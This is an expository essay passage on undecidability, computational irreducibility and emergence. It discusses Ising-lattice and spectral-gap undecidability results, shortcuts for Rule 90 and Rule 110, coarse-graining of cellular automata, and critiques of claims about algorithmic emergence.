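| a | b | E if c = 0 | E if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each row contains a single 0, under the value of c that a NAND gate would output. If a magnetic field holds a and b at chosen values, the three spins can reach their lowest energy only if c is the correct output. No three spins on a square grid are all neighbours of one another, so in practice a fourth spin, a′, has to carry a copy of a to b. The energy a + a′ − 2aa′ enforces the copy, because it is 0 when the two spins agree and 1 when they differ.

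Gu and colleagues call units like this "designer Ising blocks". They give designs for wires, a gate that copies a bit, a NAND gate, and an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Wires cannot cross on a flat lattice, but three XOR gates can swap two bits, which has the same effect. These parts are enough to build any logic circuit.

The construction needs a circuit that runs a cellular automaton. The Game of Life is two-dimensional, but simpler automata have a single row of cells, each of which updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. One of these, Rule 110, is universal. To compute the next row, the lattice copies each cell's value three times, swaps the copies into position and passes them to a block that applies the update rule. Repeating this layout sideways covers the whole row, and repeating it downwards covers all later steps. The lattice is periodic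 because every cell follows the same rule at every step.

So far the lattice has many ground states, one for every possible starting row. An external field along the top edge fixes the starting row, and with it the rest of the computation. In the resulting ground state, every block is at its lowest energy, so every gate has the right output. This static state records every step of the computation from top to bottom.

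### From the computation to the magnetisation

A magnet's magnetisation is, up to a constant, the proportion of its spins that are 1. Gu and colleagues connect magnetisation to the outcome of the computation through the automaton's prosperity, their term for the proportion of living cells averaged over all steps. For instance, one can arrange for a machine that halts to release a front of living cells that spreads forever, while a machine that never halts leaves nearly all cells dead. The prosperity then shows whether the machine halts.

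However, most spins in the lattice belong to wires and gates, and would obscure this signal. Replacing the copying blocks with "magnifier" blocks solves this problem. A magnifier also copies a bit, but it contains a large patch of spins that are all 1 if the bit is 1 and all 0 if it is 0. If the patches are large enough, they make up almost all of the lattice, and its magnetisation is close to the prosperity of the automaton. Other magnifier designs similarly link the prosperity to the correlations between spins a fixed distance apart, or to the number of ground states.

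Each question in the undecidable family asks whether the magnetisation of the ground state lies in a given range for a particular block and edge field. No algorithm can answer this correctly for every block and field. By the search through proofs described earlier, there is also at least one particular lattice whose magnetisation a theory of the usual kind leaves unproved. Many periodic Ising lattices are soluble, as Gu and colleagues say themselves, so they go too far when they write that one could assign any such property two different values and have no logical way to prove which is right.

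In *More is Different…Sometimes*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2015) adds that their argument is not a formal proof and leaves out details, so it is hard to assess how they justify taking limits on the infinite lattice. The justification matters because the magnetisation of an infinite lattice is a limit of averages over larger and larger regions, and such a limit need not exist. The work on spectral gaps is more rigorous.

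### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum system is the difference between its lowest energy and the next lowest. Materials with a gap tend to have only short-range correlations, and phase transitions at very low temperatures happen where the gap closes. Some of the best-known open problems in physics are about whether a particular system has a gap, including one Duncan Haldane raised in 1983 about chains of magnetic atoms.

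*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) is about square lattices of L by L particles, in which each particle has d basic states and interacts with its neighbours. Let λ₀(L) and λ₁(L) be the two lowest energies. A system is gapped if there is a γ > 0 such that, for every large enough L, it has only one ground state and λ₁(L) − λ₀(L) ≥ γ. It is gapless if the energies above the lowest one fill a continuous range as L grows. Some systems are neither, and Cubitt and colleagues exclude them so that the undecidability cannot come from borderline cases.

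For every whole number n, one can construct interactions such that the system has a gap of at least 1 if a fixed universal Turing machine halts on input n, and is gapless if the machine doesn't halt.

They begin with an idea of Richard Feynman's, a quantum system whose ground state contains a whole computation. The state is the sum

(1/√T) Σ |t⟩|ψₜ⟩,

in which t is the reading of a clock, |ψₜ⟩ is the state of the computer at that reading, and T is the number of readings. In the Ising lattice the steps were spread out in space, whereas here they are superposed.

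The matrices that describe the interactions have a fixed number of entries, but they must be able to encode any of infinitely many inputs. Cubitt and colleagues therefore write the digits of the input, n, into a single angle in the interactions. A quantum algorithm first reads the digits off this angle, and the universal machine then runs on them.

Giving the halting state extra energy raises the energy of the ground state if the machine halts. But the increase shrinks as the computation gets longer, and on a large lattice it vanishes. A second dimension solves this problem by making room for many copies of the computation. Raphael Robinson had found a finite set of square tiles that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats, and this pattern contains squares of every size that is a power of 4. One layer of the material reproduces Robinson's pattern, with a copy of the computation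 along one edge of every square. If the machine halts, the number of squares large enough for it to finish grows with the area of the lattice, so their combined extra energy grows without limit. If it never halts, a small adjustment keeps the total energy just below zero.

The last step turns this difference in energy into a gap. Each particle gets one extra state, and when all particles are in that state the material has energy zero. Alternatively, all the particles can take part in the computation and, at the same time, in a second system known to be gapless. Mixing the two options adds energy. If the machine never halts, the computing option has the lower energy, and the material is gapless like the second system. If the machine halts, the energy of the computing option rises without limit as the lattice grows, so the zero-energy state is the only lowest-energy state, with a gap of at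 least 1 above it.

Physicists can make other properties depend on the halting problem by replacing the second system with a different one. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) briefly reviews the construction and concludes that essentially any property of the ground state of two-dimensional spin systems is undecidable.

Physicists often study large systems by simulating lattices of increasing size and extrapolating, but the construction shows that this can fail. If the machine halts only after a very long run, small lattices have no square large enough for it to finish, so they look gapless. At some larger size, a gap of 1 abruptly appears. No algorithm can compute this size from the interactions in every case, so extrapolation cannot be guaranteed to work in general. Cubitt and colleagues also point out that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can take the system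 through any number of switches between gapped and gapless. This happens because a tiny change to the angle can give the machine a different input.

### How close the models come to real materials

Cubitt and colleagues called their models "highly artificial". They did not estimate d, the number of states per particle, but expected it to involve large exponentials. They left open whether the result holds for one-dimensional chains, which physicists usually find much easier than two-dimensional lattices.

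Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2018) showed in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* that the spectral gap is also undecidable for chains. Robinson's method has no counterpart there, because once a row of tiles contains the same tile twice, the stretch from one to the other can repeat forever. Instead, special marker states divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the machine. A copy raises the chain's energy if it runs out of space before halting, and lowers it very slightly if it halts in time. The reduction is largest when the segment is only just long enough for the machine to halt. If the machine halts, the chain therefore has its lowest energy when it divides into as many segments of that length as possible, and the total reduction grows without limit as the chain gets longer. The chain is gapless if the machine halts and gapped if it does not, which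 is the reverse of the two-dimensional result. Some chains have a constant gap at every length up to an uncomputably large one and then lose it.

Real materials tend to be more symmetric than these models. In the 2015 lattice, interactions along rows differ from those along columns. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2024), in *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians*, removed this difference and found that the gap is still undecidable when a quarter-turn leaves the interactions unchanged. They had to use interactions among four particles at a time, and their model still lacks mirror symmetry.

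Another doubt was that the earlier proofs relied on boundaries, where a finite sample can have low-energy states that have nothing to do with its interior. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) define a gap for the infinite material, using the energy needed to create local disturbances, and prove that this gap is undecidable too. But they also give an algorithm that produces upper bounds that approach the true gap, though no general rule determines how quickly. For a proposed gap, the algorithm checks whether any assignment of average values to the measurements in a small region is consistent with a gap that large. If none is, the proposed gap is too big. No algorithm can produce lower bounds that approach the true gap in the same way. So if a material is known to have either no gap or a gap of at least 1, the algorithm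 will eventually confirm that there is no gap when that is the case, but it can never confirm that there is one.

Xu and colleagues applied the algorithm to a realistic model, the kagome antiferromagnet, whose spins sit on a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. The mineral herbertsmithite approximates it. Simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence for a gap, but later ones gave signs that there is none, and the question is still open. Xu and colleagues obtained a guaranteed upper bound on the gap of 0.94 times the strength of the interaction between neighbours. The bound applies to the infinite material without extrapolation, but it does not settle whether the gap is zero. Nobody has shown that the kagome question is one of the hard cases.

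There is also evidence that undecidability can be fragile. Each marker in the chain of Bausch and colleagues adds an energy of 1/2, which exactly cancels the −1/2 from its segment and leaves only the tiny bonus. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) raised the energy of a marker by an arbitrarily small amount ε. The bonus shrinks extremely fast as the segment gets longer, so beyond a certain length, computable from ε and fixed features of the model, it no longer offsets the added energy. Whether the machine halts in a longer segment then makes no difference, and a finite check determines whether the chain has a gap. The general problem remains undecidable, since it still includes the original chains. But no real material has interactions that cancel perfectly, so this fragility is a serious weakness of the one-dimensional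 model as a description of real materials. It is unknown whether the two-dimensional model is similarly fragile. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia point out that its energy penalties add up through Robinson's rigid pattern, which no comparably simple change is expected to disrupt.

These models can be read cautiously as tools for finding out what a general method could achieve, not as representations of any physical system. On that reading, they rule out a universal test for spectral gaps but leave open whether derivation fails for any natural material.

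### Infinite lattices and finite samples

These theorems concern either infinite lattices or lattices of every size at once. For a lattice of known finite size, a long enough calculation gives the magnetisation or the gap. Gu and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that even a supercomputer able to simulate complex systems would not provide understanding without concepts such as phase transitions and renormalisation, a technique for relating descriptions at different scales. Physicists need these concepts to understand real systems, even though they apply strictly only to infinite ones.

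They are right that physicists need the infinite limit, but it is useful only when a large sample behaves almost exactly like an infinite one. Humphreys cites a definition by the physicist Geoffrey Sewell on which a real system counts as macroscopic only if it is large enough that measurements of its equation of state cannot distinguish it from an infinite system. The undecidable models can fail this condition at any size one might reach in practice. Suppose the gap in one of the lattices of Cubitt and colleagues first appears when the lattice is larger than the observable universe. Every sample anyone could make would look gapless, and "gapped", the correct answer for the infinite lattice, would describe them all badly.

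Humphreys concludes that the results for infinite lattices are not evidence that real systems have ontologically emergent states, except in a universe with at least two infinite dimensions in which such a lattice could exist. He thinks the results are still informative about prediction-based accounts of emergence and the limits of certain theoretical representations. In his view, the results for finite lattices support Anderson's claim and bear mainly on weak emergence, in which a property of the whole follows from the parts but can be derived only by simulation. He also argues that Anderson's original paper is consistent with reductionism and does not show that there are emergent phenomena.

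### One material and the whole family

Undecidability always concerns infinite families, as Cubitt and colleagues accept, so even Humphreys's infinite universe would not contain a single material with an undecidable gap. For single systems, they rely on unprovability instead. Given any consistent axiom system that an algorithm can list, there are particular materials that cannot be proved from the axioms either to have a gap or to lack one. They cannot show that any of the famous open problems is unprovable in this way.

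Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, gives an example in which decidability and provability differ. A quantum system is frustration-free if a single state gives every local interaction its lowest energy at once, as the ground state of the Ising lattice does for the lattice's blocks. Shiraishi considers whether a given set of interactions on a square lattice is frustration-free at all sizes.

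For each fixed number d of states per particle, it is decidable whether a system is frustration-free at every lattice size. The condition for each size is a set of polynomial equations in the entries of the interaction matrices, and the number of entries does not depend on the size. Hilbert's basis theorem implies that finitely many of these equations have the same solutions as all of them. There is therefore a cutoff L(d) such that any system that is frustration-free at size L(d) is frustration-free at every size, and checking that one size is a finite calculation.

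Yet Shiraishi also constructs a system that is frustration-free, although ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot prove it. A set of tiles can simulate a Turing machine so that the tiles cover the plane if and only if the machine never halts. Shiraishi takes the machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC and turns its tiles into interactions. The resulting system is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

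These two results are compatible because no algorithm can compute a valid cutoff for every d. The cutoffs grow at least as fast as the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time any halting program of a given size can run. For the d of the unprovable system, ZFC proves that a valid cutoff exists but cannot prove that any specific number is one. So a correct algorithm exists, but nobody can show within ZFC which one it is.

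Although this fact about the material is unprovable, anyone who believes that ZFC is consistent can conclude that the system is frustration-free. The additional premise is about set theory and involves no new law of magnetism. The same machine would work for the spectral gap, with the corresponding premise. Gu and colleagues suggest that in such cases physicists could adopt the value of a large-scale property as an axiom, perhaps on the basis of experiments or finite simulations. But as with Chow's bomb, observation could not supply the answer here, because a failure at a larger size would always remain possible.

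### Whether large-scale laws are independent

The claim of independence has a deeper problem, which is that in all these constructions the interactions, together with any edge field, fix the property in question. The proofs depend on this. If two lattices with the same blocks and the same field could have different magnetisations, one could not tell from the magnetisation whether the machine halts, and a method for calculating it would not solve the halting problem. The argument thus counts against the view that a general method can derive the large-scale properties of every material from its interactions, but not against ontological reductionism, which is one of its assumptions.

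The theorem also applies to large-scale laws. Suppose physicists discovered a law that used only large-scale concepts and gave the magnetisation of every such lattice from its repeating block and edge field. If they could calculate with that law, they would have an algorithm for the halting problem, and no such algorithm exists. The theorem therefore rules out a general computable law of this kind at every level of description, not just the microscopic one.

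A more modest law could still exist. It might cover only a limited class of materials, or relate the magnetisation to another measurable quantity, such as the heat capacity. Physicists do look for such laws, and the theorem does not show that they cannot be derived from the interactions. Gu and colleagues therefore do not establish that macroscopic laws are logically independent of microscopic ones. They do show that someone who knows all the interactions may have no general procedure for deriving the large-scale properties that result, which is a stronger and more precise version of Anderson's doubt about constructing wholes from their parts.

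### Undecidable wholes with computable parts

Bulin (2025) argues in *Systemic Constraints of Undecidability* that any subsystem with a functional role in an undecidable system is itself undecidable. If this were true, problems with decomposition would arise much sooner, because scientists could not rely on fully understanding even the parts.

The theorem behind the claim is about two functions. Let f_A(x) be the output of the whole system on input x, and f_B(x) the output of the subsystem. Bulin calls the subsystem causally embedded if

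f_A(x) = z(f_B(x), ψ(x))

for two computable functions z and ψ that always produce an answer. The theorem is that if f_A is not computable on the inputs in question, f_B is not computable either. The proof is short: if f_B were computable, one could combine it with z and ψ to compute f_A.

This is correct, but it is the textbook fact that combining computable functions gives a computable function, applied in reverse. Bulin denies that the result is a reformulation of that fact, but the proof uses nothing else. Everything in the formula apart from f_B is computable by definition, so any uncomputability must come from f_B. The definition would also fit an ordinary computer connected to an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, and in that case the theorem correctly implies that the uncomputability comes from the device.

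A NAND gate in a universal computer is a better test of the general claim. Removing the gate may stop the computer from working, so the gate has a functional role. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the computer will halt, but the gate only computes a table with four lines. The theorem does not apply to the gate, because no computable z could turn a single output of the gate and some other computable information into an answer to the halting problem. A computer feeds its gates' outputs back in as inputs for an unlimited number of steps, whereas Bulin's formula uses the subsystem's output once.

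Letting f_B describe the gate's entire history does not save the claim. Whether the gate ever outputs 1 when the computer runs a given program, for example, can be undecidable, but the answer depends on the program and on all the other gates, so the question is about the whole computer rather than the one gate.

The same goes for the blocks of the Ising lattice and the cells of the Game of Life, each of which follows a finite table. Undecidability arises when such parts can combine in unlimited numbers or run for an unlimited time. Scientists can therefore know exactly what every part does and how the parts are connected, yet have no method that answers every question about the wholes such parts can form.

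## Finite systems: simulation, shortcuts and short descriptions

Simulation can in principle answer every question about the future of a finite deterministic system, such as Life on a 10-by-10 board. But the system may take longer to repeat itself than anyone could wait. Suppose 300 cells, each 0 or 1, form a ring and all update at once by a fixed rule. The ring has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

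Many questions need far less work. A laptop can compute the first thousand steps with only 300,000 cell updates. Questions about very distant steps, or about all starting states at once, can be harder, depending on the rule.

### Rule 90 has a shortcut

Elementary automata are the one-row kind to which Rule 110 belongs. A cell and its two neighbours can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255. Under Rule 90 a cell becomes the exclusive-or of its neighbours, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. Writing a(i, t) for the value of cell i at step t, and ⊕ for exclusive-or,

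a(i, t+1) = a(i−1, t) ⊕ a(i+1, t).

Applying the rule twice gives a(i−2, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i, t) ⊕ a(i+2, t). The two middle terms cancel, because any value combined with itself gives 0. Two steps therefore amount to a single step with "neighbours" two places away. The same cancellation works for the doubled rule, so four steps use the cells four places away, and in general

a(i, t+2ⁿ) = a(i−2ⁿ, t) ⊕ a(i+2ⁿ, t).

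The table follows nine cells for four steps, showing only the values that affect cell 0 at the end.

| Step | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| 2 | | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| 3 | | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| 4 | | | | | 1 | | | | |

Simulation took sixteen updates to show that cell 0 ends as 1. The shortcut needs only the outermost cells of the top row, which are 1 and 0. They differ, so the answer is 1.

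Other numbers of steps take several jumps. For example, 1,000 steps take six, since 1,000 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 64 + 32 + 8. On the 300-cell ring, where distances wrap around, even 10⁹⁰ steps take fewer than 300 jumps. A huge number of possible states therefore does not by itself rule out a shortcut.

### What universality implies about Rule 110

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for Rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). The rule is universal on an infinite row. To run a Turing machine on it, one encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern with repeating patterns on either side. Cook's original proof specified how to prepare the row, and *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) adds details of when and how to read the result.

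*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) infers from this universality that finding a cell's value in a later row requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts". That does not follow, because a universal automaton can also simulate Rule 90, and there is a shortcut for finding the outcome of that simulation.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that Rule 110 needs only polynomially many steps to simulate a Turing machine. *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) gives a bound proportional to t² log t for a machine that runs for t steps. Researchers had originally assumed that the simulation needed exponentially many steps, which would have made running the machine directly an enormous shortcut.

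Their work also made it possible to say how hard prediction is. According to *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011), predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with input size. P-complete problems are the hardest in P to speed up by working in parallel. Even a vast number of processors could not predict Rule 110 dramatically faster than running it, unless every problem in P can be sped up in this way. Most researchers doubt that, but nobody has disproved it.

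Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that a single processor can solve some problems in a given time but not in substantially less. Because Rule 110 simulates Turing machines efficiently, their result also limits shortcuts for predicting Rule 110. No general method on a single processor can be exponentially faster than running the rule at determining whether the simulated machine has halted by a given step. But this limit concerns the hardest starting rows. It leaves open whether typical rows have good shortcuts, and whether a method could save, say, half the work in every case.

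### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can predict its outcome substantially faster than running it. He sorted cellular automata into four classes: those that settle into a steady state, those that become periodic or nested, those that look random, and those with localised structures that move and interact. Based on numerical experiments, he conjectured that most automata in the last two classes are irreducible. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes a broader form of the conjecture, in which most physical systems that can be simulated step by step have no shortcut to the nth step.

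The conjecture is hard to state precisely because "substantially faster" depends on the computer. A program with a table of precomputed blocks can advance Rule 110 several steps at a time, but this speeds it up only by a constant factor and does not make the rule easy to predict. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) proposes a stricter definition for functions of whole numbers. Under this definition, a function f is irreducible if computing f(n) requires following approximately the same path as computing f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n). The paper also cites earlier work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how one represents the problem.

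In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Wolfram describes it as proved that whether a general Ising model has a phase transition in the limit of infinite size is undecidable. He says only that he strongly suspects undecidability in the motion of three bodies under gravity.

Undecidability and irreducibility are different properties, although some authors use the terms interchangeably. Every question about the 300-cell ring is decidable, but simulating the ring might be the fastest way to answer some of them.

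### Hardness in a finite magnet

Francisco Barahona's *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982) proves a different kind of hardness for finite systems. A spin glass is an Ising magnet in which some pairs of neighbours have lower energy when they agree and others when they differ, in an irregular pattern. Often no arrangement satisfies every pair. For example, three spins cannot all differ from one another, because each has only two possible values. With 300 spins, there are again about 2 × 10⁹⁰ configurations among which to find the one with the lowest energy.

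Barahona showed that, for a flat lattice with no magnetic field, an algorithm can find a ground state in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the lattice's size. In three dimensions, or on a flat lattice in a magnetic field, the problem is NP-hard, which means a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a very large class of problems, including many in scheduling and route planning for which decades of work have produced none. Such a method is therefore very unlikely to exist, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

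Barahona's theorem supports Anderson's doubts about constructing wholes from parts, and it does not rely on infinite lattices. A physicist may know every interaction in a finite magnet and still have no practical general way to find its ground state. The theorem is not evidence for Wolfram's conjecture, because finding a ground state means searching among configurations, not predicting a process. It also concerns the hardest patterns of interactions, and the ground states of many particular magnets are easy to find.

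### Weak emergence

Weak emergence, which Humphreys applied to finite lattices, is the philosophical counterpart of irreducibility. In 1997, Mark Bedau defined it as the case where a whole can be derived from its parts "only by simulation". Giulio Ruffini quotes this definition in *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence*, a preprint he posted in July 2026 without peer review.

Weak emergence is compatible with the view that the parts fix the whole, and even that the whole is derivable from them, since a simulation is a derivation. But it rules out a shorter derivation. Brodu observes in *A Synthesis and a Practical Approach to Complex Systems* that people call a phenomenon emergent for reasons that range from simple ignorance of hidden relations to uncomputability. Bedau's definition is more specific, but it is hard to apply because it requires that a property be derivable only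 by simulation. Someone who saw Rule 90's patterns without knowing about the cancellation might well have mistakenly called them weakly emergent. To show that a property of Rule 110 is weakly emergent, one would have to prove that no shortcut to it exists, and for most properties nobody has such a proof.

Ruffini's formal version initially omits this condition. He calls a property weakly emergent if, for every fixed size of system, some algorithm decides whether the property holds. Every property of a finite system meets this definition, including the position of a cell's 1s under Rule 90. His later summary table restores Bedau's meaning by adding the requirement that no algorithm be asymptotically faster than full simulation.

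### Coarse-graining the elementary automata

A process that has no shortcut in full detail might still be easy to predict at a coarser level. Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) by searching for exact coarse-grainings of all 256 elementary cellular automata, and gave further results in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

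Their method divides the row into blocks of N cells and replaces each block by a single new cell. A map P determines the new cell's value from the N old ones. The coarse-graining succeeds if there is a rule B for the new cells such that two routes always lead to the same result:

- run the original rule for N steps, then apply P to every block;
- apply P to every block first, then run B for one step.

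They had to agree exactly for every possible starting row. A block's future over N steps depends only on itself and the blocks on either side, so one can check this by trying all 2³ᴺ combinations of three blocks.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of three cells with one coarse cell, which is 1 only if all three original cells are 1. The coarse cells follow Rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Solid stretches of 1s therefore shrink at a constant rate, whatever happens around them. Replacing a block with another that has the same coarse value can change the detailed pattern indefinitely far in space and time, but never changes the coarse pattern.

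Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. If each pair of cells is replaced by a single cell whose value is the number of cars in the pair (0, 1 or 2), the new rule follows the traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and 0–1 reversals. The coarse-grained version never seemed to behave in a more complex way than the original rule. But to reach 240, they counted every coarse-graining that lost some information and did not produce a constant. Even replacing 64 kinds of block with 63 symbols would count, though it hardly simplifies anything.

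### Whether irreducible rules became predictable

Rule 110 was among the 240 and was the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible. They coarse-grained it to Rule 0, which turns every cell to 0 in one step. To do this, they replaced each block of five cells with one cell, which was 1 only if the block was 01010.

This works because Rule 110 can never produce 01010. The only five cells that Rule 110 turns into 010 are 11100. Producing 01010 would take seven cells, and the first five and the last five would both have to be 11100, since each group has to give a 010. The third, fourth and fifth cells would then have to be both 100 and 111, which is impossible. A pattern that can occur only at the start is called a Garden of Eden, and many automata have such patterns.

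The coarse-grained description is therefore perfectly predictable, but its only content is that 01010 never appears after the start. *Prediction* (2010) nevertheless cites the result as showing that Rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective. Israeli and Goldenfeld themselves added the qualifier "however trivial". Course notes from the Santa Fe Institute say that, unfortunately, the projections the two found for Rule 110 relied on this trick.

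They did find another kind of simplification, which merges blocks whose difference has no long-term effect. With blocks of twelve cells, it removed 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks. But the simplified system keeps all of Rule 110's long-term behaviour, so it is no easier to predict in the long run.

A better example is a universal automaton with fourteen states by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. Its construction leaves part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell keep its value. They then grouped the cells into blocks of two and obtained a four-state automaton in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure in the original and leaves out everything else. They also pointed out that one can run Rule 110 and Rule 128 side by side in the same cells. The combination is universal, but the Rule 128 part can be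 predicted on its own.

These examples are artificial, but they show that an irreducible system can have a predictable large-scale description. Irreducibility in the details therefore doesn't prove that the quantities a scientist cares about are unpredictable, though the examples don't show that those quantities are usually predictable. Rule 146's coarse-graining is more informative than Rule 110's, but nobody has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible.

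### Searching for coarse-grainings

There are 2^(2ᴺ) possible maps from blocks of N cells to 0 or 1, and there is no obvious pattern to which ones work. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried all of them only up to N = 4. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow used an ordinary laptop to reach N = 7, where there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ maps. Their program assigns values to blocks one at a time, works out which other values these force, and backtracks when it finds a contradiction. It found 56 new coarse-grainings between elementary rules, all with blocks of five or six cells.

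Sixteen rules remained unresolved. For any fixed N, a finite search determines whether a rule has a coarse-graining. Song and Grochow had no method for proving that a rule has none at any N, which they listed as an open problem.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that larger blocks would eventually succeed. The table that gives a block's value after N steps is enormous when N is large, but a short program can generate it by applying the original rule N times. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore low for its size. In experiments with random automata, the chance of finding a coarse-graining rose toward 1 as the relative complexity fell. Much of this success came from trivial coarse-grainings to Rule 0, but the trend also appeared when Israeli and Goldenfeld required half of the possible values to map to 0 and half to 1. They could not prove that the connection holds in general.

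### A record that no law can compress

Ruffini also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but to argue for a limit. He defines algorithmic emergence as discovering, by observation, a concise and predictive large-scale model that the discoverer could not have derived by an algorithm from the small-scale laws. He gives two theorems meant to show why such derivations fail, "even for bounded systems".

One of them states that there is a fixed rule and a fixed coarse-graining for which, at every length n, some starting state produces a record x of n bits with

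K(x | rule, coarse-graining) ≥ n − c.

Here K(x | …) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given the rule and the coarse-graining, and c is a constant. In other words, knowing the laws does not help compress the record.

In the proof, a universal automaton simulates a Turing machine, and a coarse-graining records only the symbol under the machine's head. The tape initially holds n bits, and the head reads them in order, so the record is a copy of those bits. Ruffini chooses a string of n bits that no shorter program can produce. At least one such string exists because there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than n bits.

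The theorem is correct, but all the complexity is in the starting state. Someone can know how a music player works without knowing which song is on it. This doesn't make the song emergent. The system even has a concise large-scale law, which is that the record copies the tape. No algorithm can find a shorter description because none exists, so the limit isn't algorithmic either. Ruffini acknowledges part of this in an appendix, writing that the record contains bits "present only in the initial condition".

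The construction also needs a tape at least as long as the record. Suppose someone runs the 300-cell ring for a million steps and records one bit at each step. Three hundred bits are enough to specify the starting state, and about twenty more specify the number of steps. Together with a fixed program for the rule and the coarse-graining, these bits reproduce the million-bit record. The record is therefore highly compressible, although this short description works by simulating the cells and is not a large-scale law.

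Ruffini goes further in the abstract, writing that "most trajectories are Kolmogorov-random". The counting argument shows this for most strings, but a particular system's trajectories need not resemble randomly chosen strings. For example, on the 300-cell ring, Rule 128 turns every row that contains a 0 into all 0s within 150 steps.

### The best large-scale law

Ruffini's other theorem states that no algorithm can always find the best coarse-graining, even if it has the small-scale rule, the data and a limit on how complex the coarse-graining may be. "Best" comes from Kolmogorov's structure function. A model of some data x is a set S of possible strings that includes x. A good model is short to describe and leaves few alternatives. For a limit of α bits on the model's description, the structure function is

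h(α) = min { log₂|S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α },

where |S| is the number of strings in S. The quantity log₂|S| is the number of bits needed to pick x out from the rest of the set.

A string of 1,000 bits with 900 1s in no particular order has a very short model, "all strings of 1,000 bits with 900 ones". Specifying which of those strings it is then takes about 464 bits instead of the original 1,000. If the 1s followed a hidden pattern, a better model would exist. Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi proved in 2004 that no algorithm computes h in general. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the obstacle is that a shorter program that is still running might eventually produce the right output or might run forever.

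Ruffini's printed proof skips a step in extending this result to coarse-grainings. Each coarse-graining corresponds to one set S, but he does not show that every relevant set comes from a coarse-graining. A minimum over some of the sets could be computable even if the minimum over all of them is not. He reports checking the central reduction with Lean, a program for verifying proofs. The theorem may well be true when coarse-grainings can be arbitrary programs. For a finite class, such as Israeli and Goldenfeld's maps on blocks of a fixed size, an exhaustive search finds the best coarse-graining.

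The abstract makes the stronger claim that even when a concise model exists, "no algorithm can find it". This is wrong if it means a model below some stated length. An algorithm can run all programs up to that length, one step of each in turn, until one outputs the data. It will eventually find the shortest such program too, but it may never be able to confirm that no shorter one exists. Guaranteeing that a description is the shortest is uncomputable, but scientists rarely need that guarantee. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, was useful long before anyone asked whether a shorter law would fit the planets' motions equally well.

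A scientist would also want a model that gives answers in a reasonable time. If each candidate has a fixed time limit, the search for the shortest program becomes computable, because we can stop any candidate that reaches the limit. For most data, the search would still be far too slow to be practical.

### Sixteen bits

The claim that the theorems apply to a single bounded system has a more basic problem. Ruffini writes that even a 16-bit sensor reading can lead to a question that "our best compressor cannot certify as minimal", and that optimal coarse-grained laws are uncomputable in every finite digital world.

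There are only 65,536 strings of 16 bits. For a given programming language, a program could store the complexity of each one in a table. These complexities are therefore computable even if nobody knows which table is correct, just as a single yes-or-no question always has a correct algorithm. Ruffini himself correctly says earlier in the preprint that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable only when program length is unlimited.

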